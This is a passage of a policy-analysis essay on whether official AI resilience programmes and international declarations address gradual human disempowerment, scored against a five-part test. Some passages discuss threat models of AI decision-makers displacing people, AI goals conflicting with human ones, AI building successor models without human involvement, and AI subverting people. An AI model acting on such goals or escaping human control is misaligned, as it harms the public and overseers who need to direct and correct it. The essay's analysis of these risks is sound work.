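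| By what cause? | Partly: the AI need not resist anyone, but the problem is misplaced trust | Partly: ordinary use is enough, and there is pressure to deploy AI quickly, but replacing people is not a cause |
| Do losses reinforce one another? | Not in the definition | Partly: disruptions might accumulate across connected systems, but the section does not explain how |
| Can people get it back? | Not in the definition | Partly: the section asks whether changes are temporary or lasting, but has little long-term evidence |

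The Safety Report does better because it at least raises the possibility of effects on society as a whole. Its definition of agency, as written, could support a broader study if researchers examined people's opportunities to act as closely as they now examine people's ability to think.

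## Societal resilience: recovering from shocks and keeping influence

Overreliance and human autonomy mostly concern individual users, but "societal resilience" concerns society as a whole, so it is closer to gradual disempowerment. In AI policy the term usually means a society's ability to withstand harms from AI, recover from them and adapt. Whether that covers gradual disempowerment depends on what is supposed to survive. A country could keep its electricity, hospitals and payments running through every crisis and still need its citizens less each year.

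### Where the term came from

Disaster planners and climate researchers wrote about resilience long before AI policymakers did. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early and detailed application of the idea to AI. It starts by arguing that the usual safety measures, which change what AI systems can do or who can get them, become harder to apply as development gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail, and they block useful work along with harmful work.

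Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt as well. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Countries take a similar approach to climate change when they try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

Adaptation can come at three points:

- *Avoidance* makes a harmful use of AI more difficult or more costly.
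- *Defence* assumes that the use happens and tries to prevent the first harm.
- *Remedy* assumes that the first harm happens and limits what follows from it.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train people to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are worth less (remedy).

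Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep forecasting and assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. This definition does not require a sudden shock.

The paper's clearest link to an official text is a citation by Casper and Mindermann in the resilience section of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also took up the word "resilience". It invited applications for grants in "systemic AI safety" in October 2024 and announced the 20 winners the following April under the title "Strengthening AI resilience".

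### Loss of control to AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues work through the examples of election manipulation, cyberterrorism, and loss of control to AI decision-makers. The third anticipates much of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In that example, institutions turn to AI because it seems more efficient or effective than people, and AI systems might eventually replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders without anyone intending harm. Their reliance then grows because the systems' work becomes too difficult for people to check and institutions bring in AI auditors.

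On this account, the first harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on its own and on a large scale. Some of those decisions might be much worse than a person's, even if the AI is better on average. People might also lose abilities they no longer use, and if the systems' goals conflict with human ones, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

The suggested responses follow the same three steps. To avoid the problem, regulators could limit automation in some industries and government roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. As a defence, the law could protect whistleblowers and require human approval of certain decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for nuclear launches. Auditors could also examine important AI decisions before anyone acts on them. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers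 from critical roles, much as antitrust authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work or how likely the danger is.

Most of these responses would weaken as AI improved. A limit that applies only until a system proves trustworthy would end just when an institution has the most reason to replace people. An agency that looked for harmful AI executives would presumably ignore one that served customers well. The exception is a brief suggestion that AI should augment human decision-makers and not strictly replace them. Such a rule could keep people needed however good AI became, but someone would have to define the difference between helping a manager and doing most of the manager's job.

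A footnote shows how the framework might treat a milder loss. People who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn, which would leave them better off, "at least financially". The qualification matters because Kulveit and colleagues worry about people who have more money but are no longer needed.

### Three official uses

AISI described its programme on societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. AISI aims to learn how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI from data, interviews and field observations. It plans to concentrate on sectors where people encounter AI in ways "they cannot necessarily control or consent to", a phrase that comes fairly close to a concern with influence. The team's job is to monitor deployment and give the government evidence about risk.

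In July 2025 the team set out four priorities in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*: critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. It chose risks that present or near-term AI could cause, that might do serious harm, and that it thought it could track and mitigate. The last criterion is sensible for a team that has to produce results, but it excludes gradual disempowerment because nobody has a measure of the public's influence over institutions. Leaving the risk out also gives the team little reason to develop one.

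Of the four, critical overreliance sounds closest to gradual disempowerment. The team's examples are energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks, and it fears accidents or widespread system failures. If AI ran the grid almost perfectly for thirty years while the number of engineers fell from thousands to a few dozen, the team might still worry about what would happen if the AI failed, but that concern would give it no reason to worry that the engineers, like the port workers in the earlier example, had lost their bargaining power.

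Bengio and colleagues devote section 3.5 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to resilience, which they define as how well a society's systems can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe, absorption keeps critical functions going during it, recovery restores normal function afterwards, and adaptation makes systems less vulnerable next time. For an engineered disease, these might be, respectively, checks on synthetic DNA orders, quarantine, vaccine stockpiles and stronger international rules.

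They apply the same scheme to the labour market. Governments could track skills to identify threatened occupations, pay unemployment insurance, retrain people and support lifelong learning. These measures help workers who can move to other jobs, but they help much less if employers in general need fewer people, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Casper and Mindermann made resilience the fourth part of the Singapore Consensus in 2026, beside risk assessment, development and control. They argued that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough, and they wanted to prepare societal systems "for failures and misuse". Most of the goals they list fit that purpose, including defences against cyberattacks, shared incident reporting and better public understanding of AI. But they also acknowledge that AI's effects on work, education and equality are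 diffuse and hard to study, and their section on institutions for AI agents includes the sentence about avoiding gradual human disempowerment.

### A society with nothing to recover from

The main objection to applying the term "resilience" to gradual disempowerment is that it assumes a shock followed by a return to function. Relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer as their share of decisions shrinks, involves no shock. Public services may even work better than before, so a government that tracked power cuts, hospital delays and failed payments could see all three fall and reasonably conclude that its society had become more resilient.

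The change may happen without a decision that anyone notices. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that small gaps in safety do not look like a problem until they accumulate, and can then lead to a gradual loss of visibility and control. According to the same article, AI already shapes decisions in healthcare, welfare and taxation, often before anyone explicitly approves its role. Wallich was speaking personally, and about institutions that lose control of their AI systems, but citizens could lose control of an institution in the same unnoticed way.

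A more awkward problem is that needing people can itself look like a weakness. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from reaching work. They use the example to show that fragility in one system can slow recovery in another, but it also shows how much the airlines depended on their staff.

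A simple calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose a storm cuts an airline's flights to 40% of normal, and service then recovers steadily over ten days because crews cannot get to the airport. The airline loses

½ × 60% × 10 days = 3 days' worth of flights.

If automation let the airline recover in two days, it would lose only 0.6 of a day's flights. By this measure, it would be five times better at recovering because it needed fewer people. That would also make a strike easier for the airline to survive. Someone who measured only lost flights would count a strike as another disruption, not as a form of influence.

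Automation does not always make a system more robust, since it can add new points of failure. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience measures include keeping humans in the loop to maintain critical functions when AI fails. But the case for keeping people as a backup weakens as the AI becomes more reliable or as a second AI becomes a cheaper backup.

The same tension appears in RAND's analysis of competition in a world of AI risk. It treats resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from disruption from AI, and suggests that in relatively favourable futures this ability may mainly protect margins and competitive positions. Replacing staff can help a company protect both.

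### What resilience could include

A defender of the term can reply that this objection applies only to a narrow kind of resilience. The definition Bernardi and colleagues use does not require a shock, and their example of AI decision-makers involves a slow change driven by ordinary cost-benefit calculations. Bengio and colleagues write of "shocks and harms", so a slow harm could count. Adaptation can also mean changing an institution before anything goes wrong.

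Bernardi and colleagues say that some risks might cause permanent damage if they run unchecked even temporarily, which is a reason to start early. They mention a major disruption of the labour market, which could produce mass dissatisfaction and instability that would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. Kulveit and colleagues go further and expect people to lose the means of correcting the problem as it grows.

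Monitoring can also detect slow changes. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported it. This is encouraging because no single disaster was needed to reveal the trend. But people write about emotional dependence, while citizens have nothing in particular to post about when their government has slightly less reason to listen to them than it had last year.

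New institutions might also give people more say. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who expect AI to help citizens take part in government and give it continuous democratic input. They report that AI could also support government when human capacity is overwhelmed, and let it work at unprecedented scale and speed. But they warn that by helping governments analyse vast amounts of data, AI could enable surveillance and social control. Citizens might therefore gain a much better way to tell the government what they want but lose some of their power to make it respond.

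The next step would be to treat human influence as one of the things that must survive. Bengio and colleagues' glossary already has a suitable term, "collective autonomy", defined as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, with meaningful options to influence its circumstances. Section 3.5 does not use the term, but a resilience programme that did would have to assess whether the airline's staff or a city's residents could still affect what happened to them, as well as whether the planes and the water supply were running.

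Just as governments stockpile vaccines and companies keep offline copies of their data, a public body could keep a reserve of people trained to do its work without AI. This would make it easier to reverse course, one part of the five-part test. It would do much less for collective influence, because the government would depend only on the reservists. Reserving a larger share of the work for people would protect more influence, but it would cost more, and a competing country could decline to do it.

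### What the programmes measure

None of the three official programmes has an indicator of human influence over the economy, culture or the state, but they collect or propose several figures that come close to measuring it.

AISI's work on AI agents may be the most relevant. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* evaluated 177,436 tools that people created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools let an agent read or change things outside itself, such as company files and websites. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* reports that the study sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, and found a growing shift towards tools that act directly. AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI also found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

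These are useful signs that people are delegating more authority, but they do not show what happened to the people who previously held it. An agent that transfers money might replace a clerk, save a clerk ten minutes a day, or do something nobody did before. Only the first of these clearly reduces an employer's need for people.

AISI's other indicators are less directly relevant. It found that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (Vallance, 2025) reported that one in 25 did so every day. AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit ran a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The productivity figure would be the same whether an employer used a 25% gain to produce 25% more with the same staff or the same amount with 20% fewer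 staff.

| Programme | What it measures or proposes to measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Agents' tools and the authority people give them; emotional use of AI; productivity at work | Whether institutions still depend on people |
| Safety Report 2026, section 3.5 | Serious incidents; skills and threatened occupations; how prepared societies are | Who can still steer the systems that survive |
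| Singapore Consensus 2026, section 4 | How far AI developers have automated research; incidents of AI subverting people; whether safety work keeps pace with capabilities | The same questions for the rest of the economy and the state |

The Singapore figures on automated research come closest in form, though they are meant to show whether AI development is becoming too fast or too opaque to manage. A statistics office that collected similar figures for banks or ministries would still need to find out whether the remaining staff could change a decision, since a department can employ hundreds of people who only approve what a system recommends.

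There is less work on protection than on measurement. AISI's grants, worth up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total, were for projects to safeguard societal systems. Its May 2026 partnership with Microsoft includes research on societal resilience, and an earlier one with ElevenLabs concerns the security and social effects of AI voices. None of the work AISI had announced by October 2026 was described as protecting the public's collective influence. Some of it might do so indirectly, since people who have lost their savings to fraud or cannot trust what they hear will find it harder to organise. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work against AI, even for their intended purposes.

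Weak incentives are probably an obstacle as well as a lack of money. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread widely, so each company or agency tends to invest too little in it. The incentive to preserve human influence is even weaker, because the institution that would have to pay to keep people needed may itself gain from needing them less.

### Results on the five-part test

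| Question | AISI's programme | Safety Report 2026, section 3.5 | Singapore Consensus 2026, section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | Partly: it studies society as well as users, but looks for harm and dependence | Mostly fails: it is societal systems that have to survive | Partly: people collectively, but only in the part on institutions for agents |
| Over what? | Mostly fails: the concern is whether critical sectors work safely | Mostly fails: it mentions democratic input as a use of AI, but not as something to protect | Partly: the economy and culture, again only in that part |
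| By what cause? | Partly: wide deployment is enough, but the AI usually has to fail, mislead or serve a criminal | Mostly fails: the examples are attacks, errors and disruptions | Partly: economic competition appears once, beside many examples of misuse and malfunction |
| Do losses reinforce one another? | Partly: it asks how individual harms could become systemic crises | Mostly passes: weakness in one domain can create or worsen weakness in another | Partly: harms can cascade through society |
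| Can people get it back? | Not stated | Partly: recovery is central, but it means restoring function | Partly: it wants institutions to recover from disruption, but does not mention recovering influence |

Resilience covers feedback better than the other official terms do, because disaster planners are used to asking how one failure causes the next. That habit would also help them trace how one loss of influence leads to another. The term's focus on recovery is less helpful than it looks, since a society could restore every service after a crisis by replacing the people who provided it with AI, leaving people with less influence than before.

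## Human agency and human control in international declarations

Resilience programmes protect a society's services, whether or not people still have much say in running them. International declarations focus more directly on people, referring to "human agency", "individual autonomy" and "human control", often alongside democracy or humanity. They may therefore preserve the collective part of Kulveit and colleagues' claim better than other policy documents do, depending on whether the drafters meant the agency of individuals or of a whole people. A person who can challenge a computer's decision has agency, and so does a people that can change its government, but neither kind of agency guarantees the other.

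### From the user's agency to individual autonomy

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, written by an expert group, treat human agency mainly as something a user has. Under the guidelines, users should be able to make informed decisions about AI systems and, where possible, challenge those systems. The guidelines link this to the individual's right under EU data protection law not to be subject to fully automated decisions.

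Other parts of the guidelines went further, asking developers to consider effects on institutions, democracy and society at large, with a checklist that included lost jobs and skills. They also described "human-in-command" oversight, in which people monitor a system's wider economic and social effects and can decide not to use it. A society with that power over AI as a whole could probably prevent gradual disempowerment, but the guidelines applied it to one system at a time and left it largely to the organisation using the system. Article 14 of the AI Act later kept the power not to use a system in a particular situation but dropped the reference to economic and social effects. The guidelines are voluntary and require nothing of states.

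The OECD Principles assign agency in much the same way. In 2019, ministers wanted developers and users of AI to adopt safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that the safeguards should address misuse. In both versions, people hold this capacity in relation to an AI system. The ministers also wanted developers and users to respect democratic values, but they did not describe how a public would govern AI.

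The Principles give governments a separate list of tasks, which have political but no legal force. One is to secure a fair transition for workers, with training and social protection for those whom AI displaces. The ministers therefore recognised displacement as a problem of jobs and income, but a government could provide this support generously and still come to need its citizens less.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went furthest in law with its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. Article 7 protects individuals by requiring states to adopt or maintain measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy". Article 5 also protects the people as a self-governing body. States must seek to ensure that AI systems "are not used to undermine" the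 integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions, and must seek to protect democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

The word "effectiveness" is useful because democratic institutions could remain intact but become ineffective, for example if elections continued but no longer changed what the state did. However, "used to undermine" suggests that somebody misuses AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect the damage to come from ordinary use. The duty to protect democratic processes fits their argument better because it applies whether or not anyone misuses AI, although its examples concern people's voice rather than the state's need for their work.

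The convention could also slow the replacement of people by AI, because it requires states to assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights or the functioning of democracy. A state could decide that fully automated tax collection is such a use. But it only has to consider the question, and it may reasonably fear that its neighbours will decide differently. A common limit for all states could solve that problem, but the convention does not set one. It also leaves out national defence, where a government's dependence on soldiers gives people some of their strongest leverage.

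### The United Nations panel

On 1 July 2026, the United Nations released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first global scientific assessment of AI. Forty experts wrote it in their personal capacities, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The report creates no duties for states, and the experts describe it as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. They also note that it does not represent the UN's views.

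The panel uses the older vocabulary less than one might expect. In its findings on loss of control, it applies "agency" to AI systems, and says that the risk of losing control of them grows as people grant them more of it. Section 3.6 has "autonomy" in its title, but its findings, which concern languages, children, companions and mental health, do not use the word. The panel discusses collective influence more under other headings, especially power and democracy.

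Much of that concerns who owns AI. According to the panel, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, with another 15% in China. Such concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The figures measure concentration well, but not its political effect. The panel supports its more specific claim, that concentrated computing and data create a risk of authoritarianism, by citing an article by one of its members and a book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis, so the claim is more an argument than a finding.

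The panel also treats whole countries as capable of losing influence. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may be able to use AI but have little practical say over its "standards, safeguards and local fit". This loss is collective and can happen without any AI system misbehaving. The influence passes to other countries, however, and the responses the panel lists include local computing, talent and expertise. A country that built up all of these could become fully independent in AI and still automate its own civil service.

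The panel's concerns about democracy are mostly about information. It warns of "synthetic consensus", large amounts of AI-generated content that imitate public agreement where none exists. This would weaken explicit influence, because a minister who cannot tell real letters from generated ones has less reason to answer either. But a minister might also ignore letters that are obviously real if the government no longer depended on the people who wrote them.

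The panel comes closest to that possibility in its discussion of tax. If AI moves production from labour to capital in a few firms and countries, it may "raise fiscal concerns in countries that rely on taxing labour". Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about taxation on the same fact. But the panel only lists the future of labour taxes among questions that may deserve deeper study, and does not mention how the change might affect citizens' influence.

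It also cites a model of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. A milder hypothetical case shows why the share matters separately from the wage. If output rose tenfold and labour's share fell to 6%, workers would earn the same total as before:

10 × 6% = 60% of the original output.

People would be no poorer on average, and economists who tracked only wages would see no change. But workers would receive about one-seventeenth of the economy's income, down from more than half, and firms would have much less reason to produce what workers wanted.

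The panel cautions against assuming that outcome. Roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by an order of magnitude. The most exposed occupations are unusually well paid, which the panel thinks may "invert the politics of automation". Lawyers and managers are generally better placed than factory workers to lobby a legislature, so resistance might begin earlier than Kulveit and colleagues fear if those professions act while employers still need them.

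*Gradual Disempowerment* is not among the panel's 386 references. The omission is weak evidence that the panel rejected the paper, because the panel acknowledges that the path from individual interactions with AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood", and that researchers have snapshots of it but no cumulative record. The panel's process also favoured established claims. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa said that the members had written the assessment in about a month and a half, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

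The strongest statement about collective influence came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who was not on the panel. Introducing the assessment, he warned that if AI keeps advancing without shared rules, governments and people will have less and less say in what happens. This describes a gradual loss of influence, but one that governments and people suffer together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government can have plenty of say and use it without consulting people it no longer needs.

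Bengio was more hopeful at the same event. He said that developing AI to be honest might not be the most profitable approach, but that people could "make those choices collectively" by changing the rules. A society that decides what technology to have is exercising human agency. Kulveit and colleagues expect this capacity to weaken, so Bengio's point works better as a reason to act soon than as an answer to their argument.

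Governments received the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel was not allowed to recommend policies, and Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The Dialogue evidently did not settle the matter, because nearly five months later the British prime minister was still calling on nations to agree that humans should control AI. The UN resolution that set up the panel and the Dialogue also limits them to non-military AI, so, like the Council of Europe's convention, they do not cover the replacement of soldiers.

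### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for human control of AI on 30 November 2026 while answering questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. The core principle in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham was already planning in September to use the presidency to seek a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

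The compact is still an aim with no agreed text. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Even then, it would probably be a political commitment, as G20 agreements usually are. Burnham proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what "we" want, and "we" can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
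- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The public's part in this is limited to receiving information and reassurance, while developers manage the risks and experts check their work. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is a much more democratic idea. It relies on elections, an explicit form of influence, and none of the guardrails would ensure that the government still needs the people who elect it in practical ways.

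In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister raises a different danger, reading from an AI Security Institute letter which warns that companies are now using AI to build their next models. The institute was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. Control in this sense means that people can still direct and correct the technology, so a bank could replace its entire staff with obedient AI without violating the principle of human control.

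ABC News reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development. Taken literally, this would keep AI companies dependent on their engineers, who could then refuse to build something dangerous. Humans would keep their implicit influence in one important industry, but these engineers are a tiny and unusual group, and a rule for AI laboratories would not give nurses or tax officials similar leverage.

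US President Donald Trump has rejected the need for international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the United States has one. This makes agreement at the G20 harder. It also shows how vague the phrase "human control" is, since it could include control by a single president.

### Rule by a few people and loss of influence by everyone

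Official texts often conflate two outcomes. In one, a few people control AI and everyone else loses influence. In the other, nobody, including the people at the top, can steer the economy or the state any longer. The difference is easiest to see in an imaginary country where AI does nearly all the work and ten people run the companies and ministries that own it. Each of the ten can stop or redirect any system they own.

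If the ten agree to give half the work back to people and it happens, they had the power to change course. The other citizens' problem was concentrated human power, because they could not make the ten change course.

Suppose that each of the ten would like to rehire people but faces a rival who would not. Whoever rehires first loses customers, or falls behind a foreign army, and is soon replaced by someone who won't rehire. All ten still have complete control over their own machines, but none of them can change the country's direction. This is general human disempowerment, and it satisfies "humans must always retain control over AI systems" as fully as the first case does.

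The two outcomes can call for opposite remedies. A competition authority that feared concentrated power might break up the ten organisations into a hundred, which would spread control more widely but might lead to people being replaced even faster. A government that feared competition might instead put all AI under one authority, which would be free to keep people employed but extremely dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Shared rules may avoid the worst of both outcomes, since they can restrain every competitor without putting one in charge. The UN panel makes a similar point about safety when it notes that coordinated action on shared standards could avoid a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries, but it does not apply the point to people's jobs.

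Most warnings in official texts are about concentrated power. Burnham's predecessor warned in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026) that without guardrails "wealth and power might become concentrated in fewer hands". Burnham's four guardrails do not mention such concentration.

A text that covers only concentrated power still addresses much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Tom Davidson doubted that leaders would lose power, but accepted that most other people could lose it without anybody seizing it. Small ruling groups have fallen before, often because soldiers refused to shoot or workers refused to work. If AI did both jobs, rule by a few might become about as hard to reverse as a loss of influence by everyone. The first could also lead to the second, if the few had to compete with one another and gradually handed their decisions to AI.

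### A goal without a cause

These texts give some support to the view that declarations best preserve the collective claim. The Council of Europe protects democratic institutions as well as individuals, the UN panel discusses how power could move away from whole populations, and Burnham wants elected governments to shape the future of AI. The loss-of-control definitions in the EU's code and in American legal texts concern a model or system and contain no comparable collective claim.

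The drafters warned that democracy or human control might fail because of misuse, disinformation, concentrated ownership, missing rules or machines that people could no longer direct. None of them identified competition to replace people with AI as the reason. The problems they named could all be real, but a government could solve every one of them while employers and ministries continued to replace people.

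Declarations usually state aims and leave the means for later, so criticizing these for vagueness may seem unfair. Vague wording also makes agreement easier, because a state can endorse human control without admitting that its own industrial policy threatens that control. The UN panel had members from the United States, China and Russia, and would have found it harder to agree on a text that blamed those countries' rivalry for the danger.

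Climate diplomacy shows that a broad declaration can be more specific than this. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 set no binding cuts, but it named greenhouse gases as the cause and required countries to report their emissions, which gave later negotiators figures to use. A declaration on human control could commit states to report how far their tax revenue, public services and armed forces still depend on people. Governments already hold most of these figures, except perhaps the military ones, which they would be reluctant to publish. The figures would measure states' dependence on people, not people's influence over states, but they would at least direct attention to the cause that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

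### Results on the five-part test

| Question | 2019 EU guidelines and OECD Principles | Council of Europe convention | UN panel's report | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | Partly: agency belongs mainly to individual users, though both texts mention democracy | Mostly passes: it protects individuals and democratic institutions | Mostly passes: citizens and whole countries can lose influence | Partly: "humans" could mean everyone or a few people |
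| Over what? | Partly: mostly over an AI system, though the guidelines also mention institutions and society | Partly: over democratic institutions and public debate, but not the economy | Partly: over AI development, public debate and government | Mostly fails: over AI systems |
| By what cause? | Mostly fails: displacement appears, but as a loss of jobs and skills | Mostly fails: ordinary use of AI can count, but replacing people is not a stated cause | Partly: income may shift from labour to capital, but the panel does not connect this to citizens' influence | Mostly fails: AI that develops without human direction |
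| Do losses reinforce one another? | Not stated | Not stated | Partly: concentrated economic power could lead to captured regulators and weaker accountability | Not stated |
| Can people get it back? | Partly: people can override or stop a system | Partly: states must consider bans, but not whether a loss is permanent | Partly: mistakes are "not always reversible", and action may come too late | Partly: people can step in when an AI goes wrong |

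The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, the year Burnham hopes to have the compact signed. It has already asked what will happen to labour taxes if income shifts to capital. If it also asked whether governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they no longer need, the signatories could name a cause of disempowerment as well as their goal.
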